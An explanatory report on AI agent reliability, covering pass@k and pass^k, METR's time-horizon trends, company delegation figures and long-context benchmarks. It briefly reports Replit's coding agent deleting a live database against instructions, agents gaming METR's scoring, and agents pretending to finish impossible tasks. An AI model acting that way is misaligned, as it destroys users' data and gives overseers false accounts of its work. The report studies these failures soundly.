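# Whether the unreliability of AI agents is an engineering problem or a lasting limit

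## What is agent unreliability, and what would make it a lasting limit?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and responding to the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate ordinary desktop programs. Agents often fail at tasks they can do. An agent may complete a task once and fail at it the next time, or succeed with one wording of a request but not another. Some of these failures are expensive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against its instructions.

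One view is that all this is an engineering problem, which better models and better software around them will solve. The opposing view is that ambiguity, randomness and accumulating errors will keep causing some failures however good the models become. Part of the disagreement is about words, since people use "unreliable" for several faults and "limit" for several claims.

### How an agent runs

An AI agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. The model turns the prompt into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and generates new tokens one after another. Its output is either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model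 requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Every model has a context window that limits how long the prompt can grow. The window is the maximum number of tokens, counting both input and output, that the model can use in one query. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items and continues from there.

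Developers call the surrounding program the harness or scaffold. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A run may fail because the model picked the wrong tool, the harness dropped a detail when it shortened the history, or a website timed out. Because each result goes back into the prompt, a mistake at step three becomes part of the input at step four.

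To show how a task can succeed on one run and fail on the next, Rabanser and colleagues imagine a customer asking an airline's AI agent for a refund on an order. Over five runs of the identical request, with the same policy and records, the agent approves the refund three times and refuses it twice, so two customers with the same claim could get different answers. In one run the model might look up the fare conditions before it answers, while in another a slightly different opening sentence might lead it straight to a general policy page.

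### Ability and reliability

The refund agent has the ability to handle the request but lacks reliability. Ability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and testers usually measure it by the average success rate. Reliability is how dependably an agent does what it can do across repeated runs, reworded instructions and changed conditions.

Engineers have an older, stricter definition of reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and that agents so far have none of these. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which leaves unclear what counts as failure. It also meets requests that nobody listed in advance, and the software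 around it keeps changing. This report therefore uses the looser meaning for now.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each process 1,000 invoices a month and get 90% right. One always fails on the 100 invoices in foreign currencies, while the other fails on a random 100 each month. With the first agent, the company can learn the pattern, send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and let the agent process the other 900 unattended. With the second, every invoice carries the same 10% risk of error, so the company must either check all 1,000 or accept about 100 bad ones. This is why Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents can be deployed safely with guardrails if their failures are fixed and identifiable, but not if they are unpredictable.

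If the 100 fixed failures had nothing visible in common, the clerk would not know which invoices to take. Random failures have the advantage that trying again helps. If the company has a verifier (a test, program, model or person that checks whether a result is right), it can rerun the failed invoices until they pass. Rerunning does not help when an agent fails on foreign currencies every time.

Two measures capture the difference. The pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Researchers who test code generation have long used it, because a programmer can run ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. The pass^k score is the chance that all k tries succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed it in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, where nobody gets to throw away the four bad conversations and keep the good one. If each try succeeds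 with probability p and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 90% success rate, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1⁵, or above 99.99%, while the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The same agent looks almost perfect on the first measure and rather poor on the second.

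Those figures describe the agent with random failures. The agent that always fails on foreign currencies scores 90% on both measures at every k, because repeating a task always gives the same result. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore shows how much of an agent's failure varies from run to run. Testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is the share of sets of k runs that contain no failure. They then average over tasks.

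Real agents fall between the two invoice processors. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5, a model OpenAI has since superseded, ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times, so it never solved roughly a fifth of them and solved about two fifths only on some runs. In the paper's three-run tests, the same agent had an average success rate of 57.6% and solved 45% of tasks all three times. If every task had been equally hard and every failure independent, it would have solved only 19% all three times. This suggests that much of the failure is tied to particular tasks, but a large part is not. The paper attributes the unreliability to randomness during the run, ambiguity in the instructions and variation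 in the agent's plans.

An agent with 100% ability would also be perfectly reliable, which raises the question of whether reliability needs separate study. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but reply that current agents are far from 100%. Below that level, two agents with equal averages can differ in reliability as much as the two invoice processors do.

### Three claims about permanence

People who call unreliability permanent may mean any of these:

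1. Error never reaches zero.
2. Error cannot be made small enough at an acceptable cost.
3. Error comes from the situation and not from the agent.

Different claims about agent unreliability need different evidence, and only some versions of them describe a lasting limit. A lasting limit is a source of error that remains no matter how skilled the agent is or how much anyone spends. A practical limit is weaker, because further improvement is possible but would cost more than the task justifies.

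Researchers have proved mathematically that at least one kind of error never reaches zero. Language models are computer programs, and all possible programs can be put in a numbered list. Mathematicians can then define a set of "right answers" so that every program on the list gets infinitely many questions wrong. Commentators have taken this as proof that hallucinations (false or unacceptable outputs) are permanent. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but dispute that conclusion, because an infinite set of inputs can still be very improbable. For instance, there are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a trillion characters, but nobody will type one. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero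 as one likes, so errors that never disappear can still be negligibly rare. Their proof does not cover cases where the training data differ from what the model encounters in use, which is a serious omission for agents in a changing world.

Testing could hardly refute the claim that agents will never reach a zero failure rate. If an agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of runs, at 95% confidence). A proof that an agent is correct on every input would refute the claim, but nobody has a definition of "correct" for open-ended work that such a proof could use. The claim matters little in practice, though, because people accept small risks. They fly, for example, even though aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours rather than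 zero.

The acceptable error rate depends on the job. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can use a mediocre assistant, but an agent that moves money unattended must be far more reliable. In *New Paper*, a summary of their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the reliability required for high-stakes unattended work at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and doubt that agents are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

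That expectation is less gloomy than it sounds. Going from 90% to 99.999% reliability takes four tenfold cuts in the error rate. If each cut costs the same, as they assume, the total is four times the cost of the first. If each cut instead cost ten times as much as the last, the total would be 1,111 times the cost of the first, and for most tasks nobody would pay that. A curve of error rate against spending, for a given kind of task, would settle the matter. Unreliability is more likely to be a lasting limit if errors level off above the required rate while budgets keep growing, and less likely if they keep falling at a steady price per tenfold cut or a cheap verifier catches most of those that remain.

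Error that comes from the situation is the kind most likely to set a substantial lasting limit. One OSWorld task reads "Make Times New Roman the default Font." The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it fits more than one intention without indicating which is meant. The default could apply to the open document or to every future document. The GPT-5 agent changed the open document, but the benchmark required the global setting, so the run failed. A more capable agent would have had the same ambiguous instruction. When a simulated user explained what was wanted, the agent succeeded on its next attempt.

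A good experiment varies the agents' skill and the information they receive separately. If more skilled agents make the same errors from the same information, and the errors vanish once they are given the missing fact, the situation caused the errors. If more skilled agents do better without that fact, the errors came at least partly from the weaker agents' lack of skill. This test gives a less clear result in the font case, because a better agent might have asked which default the user meant. The claim is stronger where nobody is available to answer, or where the answer depends on something that has not happened yet.

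Some measured failures come from a faulty test rather than from the agent or the instruction. In another case from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the user wanted "Dim screen when inactive" switched off. The agent switched it off, but the test script checked the inactivity timeout setting instead. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many tries, the task is usually broken.

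Human workers also make mistakes, so an agent's error rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. The evaluation organization METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the kinds of task it sets for agents, and offered bonuses for success and speed. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. The rest include failures by skilled people with money at stake, but they do not give a human failure rate because they also include attempts on tasks outside the study and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. The human comparison is especially relevant to the claim about the situation, because if a competent person with the same information would go wrong equally often, the error is hardly a defect of language models.

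### Friction

The idea that the situation itself defeats good plans is much older than computers. In *On War* (Book I, chapter 7), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small failures and uncertainties that make simple plans hard to carry out in war. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He gives the example of a traveler who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night. At the next station he finds no fresh horses, or bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to arrive anywhere.

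Clausewitz argued that an army consists of individuals, though it looks like a single machine, and that the least important man in a battalion can delay it. Danger and physical exertion make this friction so much worse that he thought they could be regarded as its greatest causes. Chance also plays a large part, as when fog hides the enemy or holds up a report, or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. In the following chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he groups friction with danger, physical exertion and the problem of information under the name "general friction." He thought experience helps a general overcome some of it, but that a good general also knows not to expect a precision that friction makes impossible.

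The US Air Force pilot Zach Hughes applied the military idea of friction to AI in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020). He predicted that friction would be as common in an era of thinking machines as in any other, partly because the uncertainties of networked systems compound. He wrote before today's agents existed, and he relied more on argument and a few analogies than on measurement.

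Whether unreliability is a lasting limit matters to a common argument about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The argument is that many running copies of such an AI, with the same weights but different contexts and tasks, would work together without the friction that hampers armies and organizations. If unreliability is an engineering problem, the copies might carry out large plans more precisely than any human force ever has. If some of it comes from chance and missing information, the copies would still be subject to that part, and a plan that needs every copy to get every step right would be riskier than it appears.

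## How fast is the length of tasks that agents complete growing?

If engineering is removing agents' failures, agents should be finishing longer tasks than before, and they are on software tasks that a program can grade. In March 2025, METR estimated that task length was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, its estimate was about every 3.6 months. Figures from inside AI companies are much lower, especially when the agent has to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. Researchers disagree about how much of that difference comes from the agents and how much from the way people measure them.

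### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the agent. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To measure the length of tasks, METR first times people doing them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Seven machine-learning research problems count as eight hours each. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of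 the people who succeeded, so one very slow person doesn't raise the figure much.

Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR ran each agent about eight times per task for the 2025 paper and now runs each one six times. A program marks each result as pass or fail. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

With a length and a success rate for every task, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

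p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers that METR fits for each agent. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t (with natural logarithms) gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes if β is 1 and seven and a half minutes if β is 0.5.

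Finally, METR plots the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but according to METR, its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore combines tasks the agent can't do with tasks it can do but does unreliably, and only studies of repeated runs can separate the two.

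### From seven months to 3.6

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model, from early 2025, reached 110 minutes. Across the models in between, METR found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's staff also read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an early GPT-4 agent repeated an action that had already failed. A later model, o1, did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The two samples are not quite comparable, because o1's failures were on harder tasks. Still, METR lists greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes among the main causes of the trend, along with reasoning and tool use. At least part of the growth in horizons therefore comes from reducing the kind of failure this report is about.

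METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR dropped or rewrote tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The doubling time for task length since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89.

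The agents were the same in both calculations, but the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. A change of tasks alone can therefore shift the measured pace by about a fifth. In the 2025 paper, METR had found an even larger effect when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days.

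Within weeks, the new suite was nearly too easy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. When an agent passes nearly everything, the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

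The update of November 20, 2026 uses new and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models can complete tasks up to 27 hours long. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

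| Estimate | Doubling time | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 207 days (models since 2019) | 110 minutes (o3) |
| METR, January 2026 | 131 days (since 2023), 89 days (since 2024) | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024. The November figure is evidence that growth sped up after the first few years, but not that it sped up further during 2026. If the 50% horizon kept doubling at this pace from 27 hours, it would pass a working month (167 hours) around September 2027. The forecast in the 2025 paper was between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

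Forecasters at METR have also struggled to predict this growth. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the task length agents would reach by the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought that was much too low and guessed over 100 hours for software tasks like those in METR's suite. The measured 27 hours is much closer to the January guess, but the comparison is loose because METR's new tasks are harder.

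### The 80% horizon

A company that wants to leave an agent alone with a task needs better than even odds of success. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for two later models. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. GPT-5's horizons were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5.

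Later evidence also points to a stable ratio. METR wrote on its estimates page in 2026 that the 50% and 80% trends were still very similar. Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted METR's data for 26 models in several ways. Giving every model the same β predicted held-out results better than giving each its own on 11 of the 12 measures. A shared β means a shared ratio between the two horizons, so if newer agents had become much steadier relative to their ability, the shared-β version should have done worse.

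The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has not narrowed in proportion, and it has grown a great deal in hours, but it has shrunk in calendar time. The difference was 72 minutes for o3. At the 2025 ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of four and a half to seven hours, a difference of at least 20 hours. A ratio of five between the two horizons is about 2.3 doublings. When horizons doubled every seven months, the best agents took about 16 months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes a little over eight months.

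On tasks like METR's, unreliability at any given length has been temporary, because the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has grown along with the length they complete 50% of the time. But as agents improve, they take on longer tasks, and they remain about as unreliable as before on the longest ones they can sometimes complete. Cotra reports that of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

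Horizons at higher success rates would be even more useful, but METR does not publish them. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tests could spoil the result. METR expects it to show a similar trend. If the logistic curve held that far out and the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that is about eight minutes. This estimate is unreliable, because models based on a hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far) give different results at that end of the curve. Still, it shows that a 27-hour headline figure is of little use to a company that can accept only one failure in a hundred.

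### How solid are the estimates?

METR's time horizons are least well supported at the long end, where people quote them most. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and the lengths of the others are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of measured times. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars.

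ErnestScribbler, another LessWrong writer, reran METR's analysis without treating the human time for each task as exactly known (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. If METR's estimates of human time were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual workers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the time of people who failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR usually leaves those people out, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

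The doubling time does not change if every human time is wrong by the same factor. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is also half what it should be, and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests such an error could arise if METR put stronger people on harder tasks, which cannot be ruled out from the public data. Stronger people finish sooner, so the longest tasks would seem to take less time than an ordinary professional needs, and METR would be underestimating recent growth.

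The difficulty of tasks for AI also rises unevenly with the time they take people. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared that with how long people took. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means part of the growth during the GPT-4 era required relatively little improvement in ability. The same flat stretch makes 80% horizons unsteady. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and in that range a small change in ability moves the horizon a long way.

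METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness," such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI publication Transformer, stresses that no model had passed a 30% success rate on the messier half. But METR's 2025 paper had already reported that performance on that half, though lower, was improving at a similar pace, with no sign of leveling off. If that still holds, messiness delays agents' progress but doesn't prevent it.

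This trend may not hold for every kind of work. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

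METR's newest tests include some work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can't run its test design and get an error message, and it may take weeks to learn whether a research direction was good.

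There are signs of progress even on these tasks. METR rated the evaluation designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." Two ratings on a rough scale are too few to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The evidence so far is thin, but it fits slower progress better than a fixed limit.

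Cotra also questions whether very long horizons mean anything. Debugging one fault may take an hour of work that can't usefully be split up, because each step depends on the ones before it. A project lasting several months usually consists of shorter pieces that different people can do at the same time. If that is generally true, agents that dependably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might itself take two months.

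### Delegated work inside companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. The estimated rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

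The rise is large, but OpenAI's researchers did not give agents the same mix of tasks in both months. The figures overstate the improvement if the researchers learned which jobs suit agents and delegated more of those, but understate it if they began delegating harder jobs of the same length.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, EconoTimes reports. Some AI researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

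In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern." It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day if it describes what the system is able to do, while the November figures measure how often it succeeds unassisted across everything that researchers delegate.

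OpenAI's October figures give a rough time horizon. A logistic curve through the two success rates, each placed at the middle of its band, crosses 50% at about two hours and 15 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon for delegated work more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon rose only slightly, which is quite unlike METR's result.

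The 80% figures, however, are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far below the shorter of the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes. The 50% figures are more reliable, and they imply a doubling time of about five months, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found.

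Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Graders scored the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempt and reuse existing ideas, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. These are failures of judgment more than of coding, and they match what METR found on its tasks without checkable answers.

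### Naam's argument and the replies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that figures from inside companies show that METR's horizons are badly misleading. He says the same of the forecasts that rely on them, including *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

METR does not measure every model, so Naam estimates the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. He converts a model's ECI score into the 80% horizon it would be expected to have on METR's tasks, then divides that by the 80% horizon he draws from the company's own data. When he matches the models on both sides, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one. For Google, which published data on internal use in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the ratio is 41. The horizons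 in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times the internal ones.

Naam gets his largest ratios by comparing the companies' data with the most capable model available on September 1, 2026. He estimates that model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above.

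His 26.7 hours looks too high. In November Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours for public models, but at a success rate of 50%, not 80%. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best measured agents would manage about four and a half to seven hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's new tasks are harder than those behind the older horizons, which could account for some of the difference. Either way, a ratio of 33 is still very large, and it is much easier to defend than 133.

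Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The rough calculation from OpenAI's March and October figures supports this at 80% but shows fairly rapid growth at 50%. An argument about trends that depends only on the 80% figures is less secure than Naam's title suggests.

One of the three objections Naam records is that ECI might not be the right index for the conversion. Hong's results give this objection some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on ECI but are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. An index that misses such a large difference in practical usefulness is a weak basis for estimating the length of tasks a model can handle.

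Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents do. The 17 points fit that as well. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible. Anthropic would also have to be very far ahead, because a factor of 33 takes a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

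The remaining objection is that METR removes or repairs tasks that nobody could pass as written, whereas a researcher may hand an agent a job that needs a missing password, rests on a false assumption or has no solution. Suppose that 15% of delegated tasks are like this. To reach 80% overall, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the others. On a curve where the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon. The impossible tasks would therefore cut the measured 80% horizon to a fifth of its usual length without any change in the agent's skill. The 50% horizon would shrink much less, which may be why the company data look worst at high success rates.

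METR's and OpenAI's estimates also differ in whose time they count. METR's contractors are skilled but new to the project. In the 2025 paper, METR compared them with the people who maintain its own code and found that the contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, a task it rates at two hours could be rated at ten hours or more on METR's scale.

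Lack of context and a 15% share of impossible tasks could together produce a ratio between 25 and 90, which would account for Naam's 33 without a mistake in either set of data. The 15% is only an illustration, and the true share could be much smaller. If this explanation is right, the gap still matters, because the company has to clean up after an agent that fails because it doesn't know the project. But the remedy would be different. Better records and longer memory could supply much of the missing context, and an agent could learn to report an impossible task instead of pretending to finish it.

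Neither METR nor Naam disputes that agents are improving or that success falls as tasks get longer. METR states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and that its test tasks are much cleaner than most paid labor. Naam credits METR with understanding this and trying to correct it, and calls the agents' real-world abilities impressive. They disagree about whether the benchmark trend can be projected onto ordinary work. METR could test this directly by having its contractors attempt a sample of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, with the same instructions the agents got. The contractors' times would put both sets of figures on one scale, and the number of tasks that none of them could complete would show roughly how many are impossible.

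## How much have long-context use and instruction following improved?

After several hours of work, an agent's prompt may hold hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, files and tool results. The agent has to find the relevant parts and keep following the user's original instructions. Agents have become much better at finding information. In 2025, leading models lost accuracy on one demanding test at 32,000 tokens, while the best 2026 models rarely fail on a different retrieval test at close to a million tokens. They still lose accuracy when they have to work through a long input step by step. Progress in following instructions is harder to judge, because recent announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic omit the tests that first exposed the problem.

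### Accepting a long input and using it

A model with a million-token context window can process a prompt of that length, but its answer may not reflect everything in the prompt. For example, if a company gives a model 2,000 pages of contracts and asks whether any of them forbids subcontracting, the model can process every page and still miss the clause.

Models pick out relevant text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every earlier token. The better the match, the more weight the earlier token gets. The weights always add up to 100%, so every extra token competes for a share. Take a simplified case in which one token is relevant and its match score is s points above the scores of all the others, which are equal. In an input of n tokens, the relevant token's share of the weight is

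e^s / (e^s + n − 1).

If s is 10, the relevant token gets 85% of the weight in an input of 4,000 tokens, 41% at 32,000 tokens and 2% at a million. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel and in layers, so these figures are not predictions. But they show why a model can fail on a long input after succeeding on a short one that contains the same relevant sentence. They also suggest that length need not be a lasting limit, because s has to grow only with the logarithm of the length to keep the weight constant. Raising s from 10 to about 15.5 brings the weight back to 85% at a million tokens.

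### What the tests ask for

The oldest test of this kind, from 2023, is the needle in a haystack. A tester plants one sentence in a long document and asks the model for the fact in it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test based on whole novels, criticizes the needle test as a poor guide to real work. The planted sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find, and the model can answer without using the rest of the document.

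MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is harder because it hides several nearly identical items. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user repeatedly makes similar requests, and must then reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of the second poem about tapirs. The model has to find the poems about tapirs, tell them apart and keep track of their order.

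GraphWalks fills the prompt with a long list of links between nodes that have meaningless names. In one version, the model has to list a node's parents, meaning every node that links to it. In the other, it has to do a breadth-first search (BFS), which means following links outward from one node, step by step, and reporting the nodes it reaches after a given number of steps. If it misses a link early on, it may also miss the nodes beyond it.

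NoLiMa ("no literal matching") returns to a single planted sentence but removes the words it shares with the question. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and find the sentence among thousands of others without matching words to help.

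### How far the point of decline has moved

When Modarressi and colleagues introduced the NoLiMa benchmark in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o was one of the better models, but its score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Small open models still do much worse. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. How early a model starts to fail depends heavily on what it has to find. On a more ordinary question-answering task over the same range, Qwen2.5-7B falls only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

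The scores below come from several publishers. The GraphWalks figures are F1 scores, which penalize both missing nodes and wrong extra ones.

| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | GPT-4o | 99.3% (short) | 69.7% (32K tokens) |
| MRCR, 2 needles | MiniMax M1 40K | 76.1% (128K) | 58.6% (1M) |
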